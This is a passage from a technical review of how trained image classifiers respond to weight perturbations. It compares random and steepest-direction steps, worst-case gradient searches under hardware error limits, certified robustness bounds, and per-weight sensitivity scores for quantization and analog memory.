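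Bolshim and Kugaevskikh separated this effect of reweighting from real changes in the network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then continued training only the output layer for 60 updates with a different share of birds or ships. They measured the output layer's trace for the chosen class on the same pictures before and after. When the share rose from 10 to 19 percent, the trace fell by 0.152 percent on average over ten networks. A standard formula for adjusting predictions to new class frequencies had predicted a fall of about 15 percent. When the share dropped to 1 percent, the trace rose by 0.071 percent.

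The changes were tiny partly because the networks were already confident and the extra training was short, so longer training of all the layers might have a larger effect. The experiment did not measure how much reweighting the sample would change the trace. Still, anyone comparing maps from before and after retraining should use the same pictures for both, because otherwise a difference between the samples could look like a change in the network.

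### Batch normalization and ReLU

During training, batch normalization uses the average and spread of the current batch, which cancels any overall scaling of a unit's incoming weights. A finished network uses fixed values saved from training instead, so it doesn't cancel the change if a memory error doubles the unit's incoming weights. A vulnerability map should therefore be computed with the fixed values, because a weight change that barely affects the loss in training mode can affect it greatly in the deployed network.

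Batch normalization can make a network more or less sensitive overall, depending on the network. Yao and colleagues trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Removing batch normalization lowered the Hessian trace at the end of training for the 20-layer network but raised it for the 32- and 38-layer networks.

ReLU causes a different difficulty because it has no derivative where its input is zero, the point at which its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Sharma and colleagues note that the weight settings where this happens make up a negligible part of weight space, so a trained network is very unlikely to sit exactly on one, but it can easily be close to one. If a unit's input is 0.01, the Jacobian predicts that lowering the input by 0.1 will lower the unit's output by 0.1, but the output falls by only 0.01, to zero. If the input is −0.01, the Jacobian predicts that raising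 it by 0.1 will not change the output, but the output rises by 0.09.

Averaging over pictures helps, since a unit that is off for one picture is often on for another. Kim and colleagues compute each gradient with the perturbation already added to the weights, so their gradient steps also account for some of these jumps. By contrast, the products Jv and Jᵀ(Jv) use only the slopes at the trained weights.

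## What happened when image classifiers were perturbed

To test a predicted weak point, one can move a trained network's weights along a steep direction and compare the number of mistakes with the number after random changes of the same size. A harder test is to compare the steep direction with the worst change that a direct search can find. Researchers have run the first test on a few image classifiers. The evidence on the second comes from separate studies of different networks.

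### Random and steep steps of length 1

Raghavan and colleagues perturbed two trained networks. One had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. It correctly classified 98 percent of the test pictures in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The other was VGG-11, which correctly classified 91 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

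Moving the digit network's weights a distance of 1 in each of 1,000 random directions left its accuracy between 97.2 and 97.6 percent. Random steps of the same length left VGG-11's accuracy between 88 and 91 percent. Moving the weights by at most 1 along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues reduced the digit network's accuracy to 70 percent and VGG-11's to 13 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

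This gap fits the small share of directions classed as vulnerable. A random step of length 1 typically moves VGG-11's weights less than 0.01 along all the vulnerable directions combined, while a steep step can move them the full distance of 1. In the digit network, a random step of the same length typically moves the weights about 0.03 at most along the vulnerable directions.

Raghavan and colleagues set the cutoff for a vulnerable direction at an eigenvalue of 0.001, which they describe as a performance change of 0.1 percent per unit of weight change. "Performance change" here means the squared change in the network's outputs, not a change in accuracy. A squared change of 0.001 shifts the logits by about 0.03 in total, enough to change the label only for pictures on which the network was almost undecided.

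After the steep step, VGG-11 labeled most of the CIFAR-10 pictures as automobiles. We would expect this if the step raised the automobile logit for nearly all pictures. In the theory of very wide networks, the steepest directions are the average gradients of the logits, and a step along one of them has this kind of effect.

### How much each weight changes

In a footnote, Raghavan and colleagues put the average change to an individual weight at less than 10⁻⁶, which is far too low. In a step of length 1, the squared changes add up to 1, so for the digit network, which has 266,610 weights including biases, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 1/√266,610, or about 0.002. If their VGG-11 has 28 million weights, like the version Papyan studied, its typical change is about 0.0002. A network would need more than a trillion weights for its typical change to be below 10⁻⁶.

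The footnote may refer to the average squared change, which is 1 divided by the number of weights. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for 28 million weights, but still 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the digit network.

The correction makes the network's tolerance of random changes more impressive. Common rules for choosing starting weights would set those in the digit network's first layer to about 0.02 to 0.05. If the trained weights are similar in size, a random step of length 1 changes them by roughly 4 to 10 percent, which is comparable to the errors in existing analog memory. The network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

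A step of length 1 in a steep direction has the same root-mean-square change per weight as a random step of that length. But the change may be spread unevenly across the weights, so some may move much farther than 0.002.

### What the 2020 experiments leave open

These results show that weight changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage depending on their direction, but they do not test the ranking of directions in detail. Raghavan and colleagues compare many random steps with steep steps, for which they report only one accuracy per network. They do not report how the predicted change in outputs correlates with the measured loss across many perturbations. Without that, we can't tell whether the steepest direction does more damage than the tenth steepest, or whether the predicted amount of change is accurate over a distance of 1.

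Adding an eigenvector to the weights can affect accuracy very differently from subtracting it, even though both steps give the same predicted squared change in the logits. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and one step raises the automobile logit so much that the network labels every picture an automobile. Accuracy falls to 10 percent. If the opposite step lowers that logit by the same amount, the network mislabels only the automobiles, and accuracy falls by no more than 10 points. A full test would therefore report results for both signs.

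The comparison also lacks a gradient-based baseline, such as repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss. Random steps are a weak baseline, so beating them doesn't show how close the damage from the steep directions comes to the worst case.

### Much longer steps in flat directions

If the ranking is right, a network should also tolerate long steps in flat directions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, tested this on a small convolutional network with about 62,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They computed the 200 steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian and moved the weights by increasing distances in directions perpendicular to all of them. The network gave more than 99 percent of the pictures the same label as before.

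Counting unchanged labels is stricter than measuring accuracy, because a network can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. The result held for training and test pictures, so the flatness was not just a product of the training sample.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of avoiding the 200 steep directions. These are only 0.3 percent of the 62,000 directions, so removing them shortens a random step by less than 0.2 percent on average. The ideal control would be the same random step with its steep part left in. Maddox and colleagues instead compared the flat steps with steps in steep directions, so their results do not show how much of a random step's damage comes from its small steep part.

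One network was small enough for every eigenvector to be examined. It had 2,181 weights and classified 1,000 points arranged in spirals on a plane. A step of length 10, half the length of the network's entire weight vector, changed no labels when taken within the 500 flattest directions. But a step of length 0.1 within the three steepest directions substantially moved the boundary between the classes.

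The predicted damage grows with the square of the distance, so steps of length 10 and 0.1 would do equal predicted damage only if their eigenvalues differed by a factor of 10,000. The longer step did less damage here, so the difference in sensitivity was larger still, at least over these distances. Maddox and colleagues found that the loss eventually rose along the flat directions too, but only after changes much longer than the weight vector.

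These experiments used the Hessian, which can differ from the output metric, especially in flat directions. They support the general idea that networks have a few sensitive directions and many insensitive ones, but they do not directly confirm the output metric's ranking.

### Steep directions and the learned weights

Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, a master's thesis at Leipzig University, found that the steepest directions do not contain most of what a network has learned. Haink split the weight vectors of trained networks into components along the Hessian's eigenvectors and measured the size of each component. The components along the steepest eigenvectors were very small. In one layer with 8,192 weights, the largest components lay roughly between the 500th and 2,000th steepest eigenvectors.

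Haink then used these components to rebuild a trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units and about 42,000 weights. Starting with all weights at zero, Haink added the components in order of eigenvalue magnitude, largest first. Accuracy did not begin to improve until about the 2,000th component and reached its full level at about the 2,500th, so the steepest directions alone were not enough to make a working classifier.

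This is consistent with the 2020 results, because removing a component is a different perturbation from taking a step of fixed length. To second order, and ignoring the gradient, removing a component of length c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λc². Suppose a steep direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and a component of 0.01, while a flatter one has an eigenvalue of 1 and a component of 2. Removing the component raises the predicted loss by 0.005 in the steep direction and by 2 in the flatter one. A step of length 0.1 reverses the order, raising the predicted loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and by 0.005 in the flatter one.

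Haink's measurements along single directions agree with this explanation. The loss rose more sharply along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue than along the eigenvector on which the network's weights had their largest component. But the weights' component along the steeper eigenvector was so close to zero that removing it changed them very little. The quadratic formula correctly predicted that removing a large component would cause severe damage, but it could not give the exact amount because it was accurate only for steps of up to about 0.1.

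A vulnerability map used to decide what to delete from a network needs to account for the size of each component as well as the steepness of its direction, while steepness is enough for noise of a given size.

### Larger amounts of random noise

Random weight changes become harmful once they are large enough. *CorrectNet* (2022) simulates errors in analog memory by multiplying every weight by a random factor e^θ, so larger weights change more and no weight changes sign. It tests VGG16, a deeper relative of VGG-11, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on datasets including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Even relatively small variations noticeably reduced accuracy, and larger ones made the networks unusable.

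The apparent conflict with the 2020 results is at least partly due to the size of the perturbations. Proportional noise with standard deviation σ produces a perturbation about σ times as long as the weight vector. A network with 28 million weights of typical size 0.02 has a weight vector of length about 106, so 10 percent noise produces a perturbation of length about 11. Its predicted squared effect on the logits is more than 100 times that of a step of length 1 in the same direction.

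*CorrectNet* attributes the damage to errors that build up from layer to layer, with later layers amplifying earlier errors. The Jacobian accounts for this amplification but not interactions between errors in different layers, which matter more as the noise grows.

In most image classifiers, the layers before the last turn a picture into a list of activities, called its representation, and a final linear layer, called the readout, turns that list into logits. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping Parameter Space* that learned representations are much less sensitive to weight noise than linear readouts. They judged the quality of the representations with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the labeled pictures whose representations are closest to its own.

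Accuracy can collapse even when the representation still separates the classes as well as before. Suppose noise adds the same list of numbers to the representation of every picture. The distances between pictures do not change, so each picture keeps the same neighbors. However, the final layer turns the shared shift into the same change in logits for every picture, and this change may favor one class. VGG-11's switch to labeling most pictures as automobiles would fit this pattern, although Raghavan and colleagues did not test its representation.

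### Direct search for the worst change

A direct search uses gradients to look for the most damaging perturbation within a limit. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, adapted a method called projected gradient descent, which researchers often use to find small changes to a picture that fool a classifier. Each step of the search works as follows:

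1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already perturbed weights.
2. Move every weight up or down by the same small amount, whichever way raises the loss.
3. If any weight is now farther than ε from its trained value, move it back to that limit.

On a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, a search with 200 repetitions cut accuracy from 58.73 to 13.08 percent when ε was 0.001. Raising ε to 0.0019 reduced accuracy to 10 percent, the same as random guessing.

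The limit of 0.001 applies to each weight separately, so if all n weights move by 0.001, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.001 × √n. The number of weights in this network depends on how its convolutional layers treat the edges of a picture and whether they shrink it before the fully connected layers. The plausible range is about 270,000 to 8.5 million weights, which gives a maximum length between 0.5 and 2.9. Changing every weight by 0.001 could therefore be a shorter or longer step than those in the 2020 experiments.

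The conversion is more exact for Tsai and colleagues' digit classifier, which had 110,912 weights in fully connected layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, with no biases. With ε at 0.001, the perturbation was at most 0.33 long and reduced accuracy to 70.32 percent. With ε at 0.005, it was at most 1.67 long and reduced accuracy to 19.01 percent.

The worst perturbation within a Euclidean distance of 0.33 must do at least as much damage as the perturbations in these results, because every perturbation that changes each weight by at most 0.001 also lies within that distance. It could do more, since a Euclidean limit lets a search change the most sensitive weights by more than 0.001 and leave the others almost unchanged.

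Tsai and colleagues also trained networks to resist such changes by adding a penalty based on how far errors in the weights could shift the gaps between logits. With ε at 0.001, one of these networks kept 33.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.08 percent for the ordinary network. Its accuracy without perturbation was lower, at 51.1 percent instead of 58.73 percent. Rounding the weights to two bits, a change no attacker had designed, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 85 percentage points and a resistant one's by about 29.

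### The worst case within a hardware limit

Hardware engineers have run a similar search over the weight errors that a chip allows. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) studied analog chips that use write-verify checks to limit the error in each weight. Their model sets this limit at 0.03. They cite earlier work in which such checks kept the average loss of accuracy below 0.5 percent.

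The three researchers tested four combinations of network and data: LeNet on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For each one, they ran 100,000 random trials and recorded the highest error rate, then searched for the worst set of weight errors within the same limit. The search found sets that produced error rates close to 100 percent, far above anything in the random trials. Qin and colleagues, whose team includes all three, stress that the random trials appeared to have converged, since the average accuracy had settled.

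Accuracy provides no useful gradient for a search to follow, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of correct answers the same. Yan and colleagues replaced accuracy with a function of each picture's margin, the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. They compared their method with the kind of search Tsai and colleagues used, which raises the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy search reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, while the margin-based search reduced it to nearly zero.

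The choice of objective may explain the difference. The cross-entropy loss can keep growing on pictures the network already gets wrong, so a search can raise it without causing new mistakes. Yan and colleagues' function has a cutoff at zero margin, which is meant to stop the search from gaining more from a picture once the network misclassifies it.

A limit of 0.03 per weight still allows a long perturbation in a large network. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the limit applies in the same units as the weights, moving them all by 0.03 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 100. The failures therefore do not show that a perturbation of length 1 would ruin these networks.

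The worst combination may also be so rare that no real chip ever has it, so Qin and colleagues suggest judging chips by a percentile, such as the accuracy that 99 percent of randomly perturbed copies reach or exceed. In 100,000 trials, 1,000 copies would fall below that level, which is enough to estimate it well. This measure suits random manufacturing errors, but it is of little use for predicting the damage from an attacker, who can search for the rare combination.

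Yan and colleagues found that existing ways to make networks more tolerant of weight changes on average, such as adding random noise during training, either helped little in the worst case or required too many resources. This is a reason to test protective measures against damaging weight changes as well as random ones.

### Steep directions compared with direct search

None of these studies compares steep eigenvectors with a direct search on the same network at the same Euclidean length. The table shows their separate results side by side, which is the closest comparison available. For the searches, it gives the greatest length the limit allows.

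| Study | Network and data | Type of change | Euclidean length | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and colleagues | 266,610 weights, MNIST | Random | 1 | 97.2–97.6% |
| Raghavan and colleagues | 266,610 weights, MNIST | Steep eigenvectors | Up to 1 | 70% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 110,912 weights, MNIST | Gradient search | Up to 0.33 | 70.3% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 110,912 weights, MNIST | Gradient search | Up to 1.67 | 19.0% |
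| Raghavan and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Random | 1 | 88–91% |
| Raghavan and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Steep eigenvectors | Up to 1 | 13% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Gradient search | Up to 0.5–2.9 | 13.1% |

On MNIST, the gradient search brought accuracy to about 70 percent with a perturbation at most a third as long as the maximum allowed for the steep step. This suggests that the gradient search does more damage for a given length, but the two networks differed in size, depth and training, any of which could explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 results are even harder to compare. Both methods left accuracy at about 13 percent, but VGG-11 started at 91 percent and the smaller network at 58.73 percent, and the length of the search's perturbation is uncertain by a factor of almost six.

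A well-designed search is likely to do more damage than a straight step along an eigenvector. It recomputes the gradient as the weights move, so it can adjust to changes in the network's sensitivity. It also uses the correct labels, so it can choose whichever sign of the change causes more mistakes.

The small-network test by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, since their repeated gradient steps found almost the same direction as the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric. But they were trying to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible, while Tsai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues were trying to cause errors.

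## From changed outputs to wrong labels

A correctly labeled picture becomes mislabeled only when its margin, the correct logit minus the largest other logit, falls below zero. The output metric ignores margins because it averages squared changes in the logits. A change of a given size counts the same whether it widens or narrows the margin, and whether the margin was large or small to begin with.

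Suppose one picture has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of 0.2. Perturbation A lowers the first picture's correct logit by 3, and perturbation B lowers the second's by 0.3. Neither affects any other picture. The squared changes are 9 and 0.09, so by the output metric, A is a hundred times as damaging. But A leaves a margin of 7 and causes no error, while B reduces the margin to −0.1 and causes one. Reversing B would raise the logit by 0.3, which gives the same squared change but increases the margin to 0.5.

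Whether a label changes also depends on which logits change. Lowering the correct logit by 1 and raising its closest rival by 1 closes a margin of 2 with a squared change of only 2. Raising all the logits of a ten-class network by 2 gives a squared change of 40 but affects no label. The Fisher metric leaves out such shared shifts.

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) shows how much the measure of output change can matter. Tarawneh added random noise to networks' weights and activities and found the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway to guessing. In theory, that level times the network's amplification of small noise should be roughly constant. Across nine language models, the product varied about a hundredfold when Tarawneh measured amplification from the raw logits. With the KL divergence, which the Fisher metric approximates, the product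 stayed between 1.01 and 1.13 for the four GPT-2 models and between 1.2 and 4.2 for the five Pythia models. The two measures gave similar results for ten-class image networks, probably because ten logits leave less room for irrelevant changes than a language model's roughly 50,000.

### What a small average rules out

The output metric can still put an upper limit on the number of errors. Closing a margin of m requires a squared logit change of at least m²/2, and a change of exactly that size closes it only if the correct logit falls by m/2 and its rival rises by m/2.

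Suppose a perturbation causes an average squared change of 0.01, and 3 percent of the pictures are correctly labeled with margins below 1. A correctly labeled picture with a margin of at least 1 can become mislabeled only if its squared change is at least 0.5. Because the average is 0.01, at most 2 percent of the pictures can change that much. Even if the network also mislabels all the low-margin pictures, the perturbation causes new errors on at most 5 percent of the pictures.

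The output metric sets no matching lower limit on how many labels change. An average squared output change of 9 could change every label or none. The metric is therefore better for identifying safe directions than for predicting how many errors a steep direction will cause.

### The smallest change in one layer

One can also start from the wrong label and work out how small a weight change could produce it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, derive an exact formula for changes to a single layer. Let z be the list of activities entering the layer, W its weight matrix and u = Wz its output, which the later layers turn into logits. For one picture, the calculation has three steps:

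1. Choose the new logits, for example ones in which the rival class is just ahead of the correct one.
2. Work backward through the later layers to find the layer output u* that would produce those logits.
3. Change the weights by (u* − u)zᵀ/|z|².

Multiplying this change by z gives u* − u, as required. The change has length |u* − u|/|z|. Any other solution is this change plus a part that is perpendicular to it and has no effect on this picture, so it is longer.

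In the last layer, u is the list of logits, so step 2 is unnecessary. The smallest change that closes a margin of 2 moves two logits by 1 each, so |u* − u| is √2. If the activities have a length of 5, the smallest weight change has a length of √2/5, or about 0.28.

The formula extends to several pictures, so one can change some outputs while keeping others the same, but an exact solution may not exist. For example, if two pictures produce identical activities at the layer, no change to its weights can give them different logits.

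Step 2 assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that one can recover a layer's output from logits close to the current ones. ReLU can break this assumption because it turns every negative number into zero. The formula still works if the relevant units have positive inputs both before and after the change. Pooling layers, which replace a group of activities with their maximum or average, also lose information. One can choose a layer output that gives the right pooled values, but the resulting weight change may be larger than necessary.

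Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points in a plane into four classes. The network used leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. For one point, they trained each layer separately to make the network give the wrong label, penalizing the length of the weight change.

| Layer | Minimum length from the formula | Length with weak penalty | Length with strong penalty |
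|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566, label changed | 0.043, unchanged |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654, label changed | 0.126, unchanged |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264, label changed | 0.130, unchanged |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195, label changed | 0.110, label changed |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406, label changed | 0.112, label changed |

Every change that altered the label was longer than the calculated minimum. The closest were within 7 percent of it.

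The minimum is the smallest weight change that produces the logits chosen in step 1. For the logits that Evans and Tanner chose, it is also the smallest last-layer change that produces a wrong label. In earlier layers, a smaller change might produce a wrong label through different logits, although their training runs did not find one.

### A bound for changes to any layer

Evans and Tanner have no such formula for changes to several layers at once. They do prove that allowing more layers to change can never increase the length required, since the extra layers can always stay the same. They also give a lower bound that covers changes to any number of layers. A perturbation d can change a picture's label only if

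margin ≤ √2 · L · |d|.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the length of the change in the logits to the length of the weight change d. The change in the logits therefore has length at most L|d|. A change of that length shrinks the gap between two logits most when the larger falls and the smaller rises by the same amount, which reduces the gap by √2 L|d|.

To first order, L is √λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ for that picture, because the squared change in the logits is at most λ₁|d|². A label change therefore requires

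|d| ≥ margin / √(2λ₁).

For a margin of 2 and an eigenvalue of 50, the right-hand side is 2/√100, so no perturbation shorter than about 0.2 can change the label. In the last layer alone, L is exactly |z|, so with a margin of 2 and activities of length 5, the bound is again 0.28, which equals the exact minimum.

This calculation uses the eigenvalue for one picture, not the average over many. Computing the distance for every correctly labeled picture gives an upper bound on the loss of accuracy, since a perturbation of length 0.1 can cause errors only on pictures whose distance is 0.1 or less. The true loss is probably smaller, because different pictures usually have different worst directions and one perturbation can't point in all of them.

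The bound is a guarantee only if L holds for all the weight settings that the change could reach. Using √λ₁ at the trained weights as L gives only an estimate. For example, the two-weight network at (1, 1) has an output of 1. If the label changes when the output exceeds 5, the estimated distance to that change is 4/√2, or about 2.83, because the output's gradient has length √2. The label actually changes at a distance of about 1.75, because the output becomes more sensitive as the weights grow.

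Evans and Tanner checked the bound on a ten-layer network without activation functions, retraining one layer at a time after changing the label of a single training point. No successful weight change was shorter than the bound, and the bound followed a similar trend across layers to the lengths they found. They attribute the gap between the two to activities and logit changes that did not line up with the directions the layers amplify most. The retraining also had to preserve the other points' labels, which the bound does not require, and this may have contributed to the gap.

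### Limits on each weight

Other bounds assume that each weight changes by at most ε, which suits rounding and hardware tolerances better than a limit on the total length of the change. Tsai and colleagues show that changes to the last layer can reduce a margin by at most 2ε times the sum of the activities entering that layer. With 100 activities of 0.5 each, an ε of 0.001 can reduce a margin by up to 0.1. A margin of 2 is therefore safe for any ε below 0.02. The bound is exact because every weight leading to the correct logit can fall by ε while every weight leading to the rival logit rises by ε.

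For a change in an earlier layer, the bounds multiply the possible error by a factor for each layer it passes through. Each layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any unit in that layer. If the factor is 5 in each of three layers, the possible error grows 125-fold. This calculation assumes that errors never cancel, even though networks have both positive and negative weights. Evans and Tanner call these bounds pessimistic because they treat every layer as the worst case.

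Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, account more fully for how a network responds to a particular picture. For a given ε, they calculate the range of possible inputs to each ReLU and enclose its graph between two straight lines over that range. They use these lines to calculate a lower bound on the correct logit and an upper bound on every other logit. If the correct logit's lower bound is above all the other logits' upper bounds, no weight change within ε can make the network mislabel the picture. The method searches for the largest ε that meets this condition.

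Weng and colleagues compared these certified limits with the weight changes from an attack that alters one layer to make the network mislabel chosen pictures. The attacks reduced the accuracy of a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 from 56.7 percent to between 50 and 52 percent.

| Layer | Certified limit per weight | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000004 | 0.036 | 9,000 |
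| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.040 | 800 |
| 9 | 0.0007 | 0.056 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 6 |

They take the pattern as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they note that the straight-line approximation gets looser with each layer it passes through. From layer 10 to layer 7, the attack's weight changes shrank about fourfold while the certified limit shrank nearly 7,000-fold, so most of the drop in the limit probably comes from the approximation. The ratios may overstate how loose the limits are, because the attack may not have found the smallest harmful change.

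Exact limits are probably out of reach for large networks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies how hard it is to prove that a ReLU network's output stays safe for every combination of weight errors within given limits. He proves that this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real values of its variables, even for a single fixed input and very small weight errors. A ReLU network's equations are piecewise linear when only the pixels are uncertain, but uncertain weights multiply activities that depend on other uncertain weights, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Wurm's proof uses weights shared between several places in the network, as in convolutional layers. It is not yet known how hard the problem is for networks without shared weights when each weight has its own limits.

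### Scores that take margins into account

One can also estimate how many labels will change, rather than guarantee that they will stay the same. Test prediction variance (*TPV*), a 2025 measure of sensitivity to weight noise, is the plain average squared change in a network's outputs, so it has the same limitations as the output metric. Dividing each picture's squared change by its squared margin would correct one of these limitations.

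*Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) derives a score of this kind for a linear classifier with two classes. If the classifier rounds its weights to a grid with spacing s, the probability that rounding changes a decision is at most

(s²/24) × the average of (|x|² + 1)/(score)².

The classifier outputs a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the score's absolute value acts as the margin. The term |x|² + 1 is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the weights and the bias, which equals the trace of the output metric for one input. *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag, 2017) extends the approach to deep networks, using backpropagation to compute bounds on the accuracy of a network that stores numbers with limited precision.

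The same idea can rank directions. For each picture, let g be the gradient of the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, and let m be the margin. Averaging ggᵀ/m² over the pictures gives a margin-weighted metric, and the usual matrix-vector products can find its steepest directions. Pictures with margins near zero would dominate the average, so 1/m² needs an upper limit. If correct labels aren't available, the gap between the two highest logits can replace the margin, but the score then predicts changed labels rather than errors.

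A squared score is still the same for a perturbation and its reverse. To tell them apart, one can divide the predicted fall in the margin by the margin itself, without squaring. An error occurs when the result exceeds 1. The table lists each score for perturbations A, B and the reverse of B, assuming only two possible classes for each picture.

| Score | A | B | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change in logits | 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
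| KL divergence predicted by the Fisher metric | 0.0002 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Squared change in margin ÷ squared margin | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Fall in margin ÷ margin | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Error | No | Yes | No |

The Fisher metric ranks A and B correctly because it gives little weight to confident predictions, but it would still rank A below B if A lowered the logit by 12 and caused an error.

For many pictures, one can replace the signed score with a count of wrong labels, found by adding the predicted change Jd to each picture's logits. For a single perturbation, this has little advantage over running the damaged network, which takes similar computation and gives the true count. It is more useful for exploring a few steep directions together. After computing Jv for each of ten eigenvectors v, one can predict the logits for any small combination of them, with either sign on each, by scaling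 and adding these changes.

Tarawneh found that margins did not determine how much random noise a network could tolerate, although in theory they should improve predictions. Across thirteen types of network, accuracy fell halfway to chance when the noise level was about 1.45 divided by the amplification, usually to within about 15 percent. This formula doesn't use margins, but it measures amplification by KL divergence, which already gives more weight to uncertain pictures. Margins may matter more for smaller losses of accuracy, because by the halfway point many pictures with wide margins must also have changed labels. The experiments also compared networks under random noise, not different directions of weight change within one network, where the sign of a change could matter much more.

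## Ranking single weights and whole layers

Deciding which memory cells to protect or which layers to store with more bits requires a score for each weight or layer. A steep direction is hard to use for this because it usually involves many weights at once. If errors in different weights are independent, the diagonal of the Fisher metric is enough to compute the scores.

### A score for each weight

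The predicted KL divergence for a perturbation d is ½dᵀFd. Written out, this is half the sum of Fᵢᵢdᵢ² over all the weights, plus the sum of Fᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all pairs of different weights. If every error averages zero and is independent of the others, each product dᵢdⱼ also averages zero, and the pairs drop out. The expected damage is then

E[KL] ≈ ½(F₁₁E[d₁²] + F₂₂E[d₂²] + … + FₙₙE[dₙ²]).

Each weight's score is its own term, ½FᵢᵢE[dᵢ²]. Fᵢᵢ measures how strongly the weight affects the predicted probabilities, and E[dᵢ²] is the average squared error that the hardware or rounding causes in the weight. Zandonati and colleagues derive their quantization score this way. In *U-SWIM*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2024) derive the same formula from the Hessian, whose diagonal matches that of the Fisher metric in a ReLU network.

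To get all the diagonal entries at once, one computes gradients for randomly drawn labels, as when estimating the trace, then squares each gradient entry and averages the squares over the pictures. Squaring has to come first because gradients for different pictures partly cancel when averaged.

In the two-weight classifier at (2, 0.5), with a logit of 1, the diagonal entries are 0.049 and 0.786. Independent noise of 0.1 on each weight gives scores of 0.0002 and 0.0039, so the second weight causes 94 percent of the expected damage. If the noise is instead 10 percent of each weight, the two scores are equal.

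A layer's score is the sum of its weights' scores. If every weight in the layer has the same noise variance, the score is half that variance times the trace of the layer's block of F. The layer with the highest score is not always the best one to protect. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights with diagonal entries of 0.01, and another has 100,000 weights with entries of 0.001. Noise in the larger layer causes ten times as much expected damage in total, but protecting a single weight prevents ten times as much damage in the smaller layer.

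### What the diagonal leaves out

The formula gives an average over many independent errors, but for one particular set of errors, the pairs can matter a great deal. In the two-weight classifier, the predicted KL divergence is 0.0061 if both weights rise by 0.1, and 0.0022 if one rises and the other falls by 0.1. The diagonal formula gives their average, 0.0042, in both cases.

The gap can be far larger in a big network. Suppose a network has one output and a million weights, and raising any weight by 0.001 raises the output by one-millionth. If every weight rises by 0.001, the output rises by 1, so the squared change is also 1. The diagonal of the output metric predicts a squared change of one-millionth, which is a million times too small. That prediction would be correct on average if each weight were independently equally likely to rise or fall by 0.001.

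Yan and colleagues argue that their score remains acceptable when errors are correlated, because the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are orders of magnitude smaller than the diagonal ones. This argument is weak because a million weights form about 500 billion pairs. Even if each off-diagonal entry were a thousandth the size of a diagonal one, their combined effect could be a thousand times that of the diagonal if the errors made all the off-diagonal contributions add up instead of cancelling. Qin and colleagues describe worst-case failures of this kind, which come from combinations of errors that are each small enough to pass a hardware check.

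Pairs of errors can also reduce the damage. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, work through an example with a filter that detects edges by subtracting neighboring pixels from each other. If weights wᵢ and wⱼ both get the wrong sign, the average squared change in the filter's output is

4(wᵢ²Σᵢᵢ + wⱼ²Σⱼⱼ + 2wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values. The last term is negative if the weights have opposite signs and the pixels tend to be bright or dark together. With weights of 1 and −1, pixel variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, one error gives a squared change of 4, but both together give only 0.8. Adding up the separate scores would predict 8.

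Rounding is a single known perturbation, so one could include every pair of weights by computing ½dᵀFd, where d is the vector of rounding errors. The diagonal formula is popular because it is easier to reuse. With one trace per layer, an engineer can score any assignment of bits to layers by addition, which helps because 20 layers with four options each allow about a trillion assignments.

### Predicting accuracy after rounding

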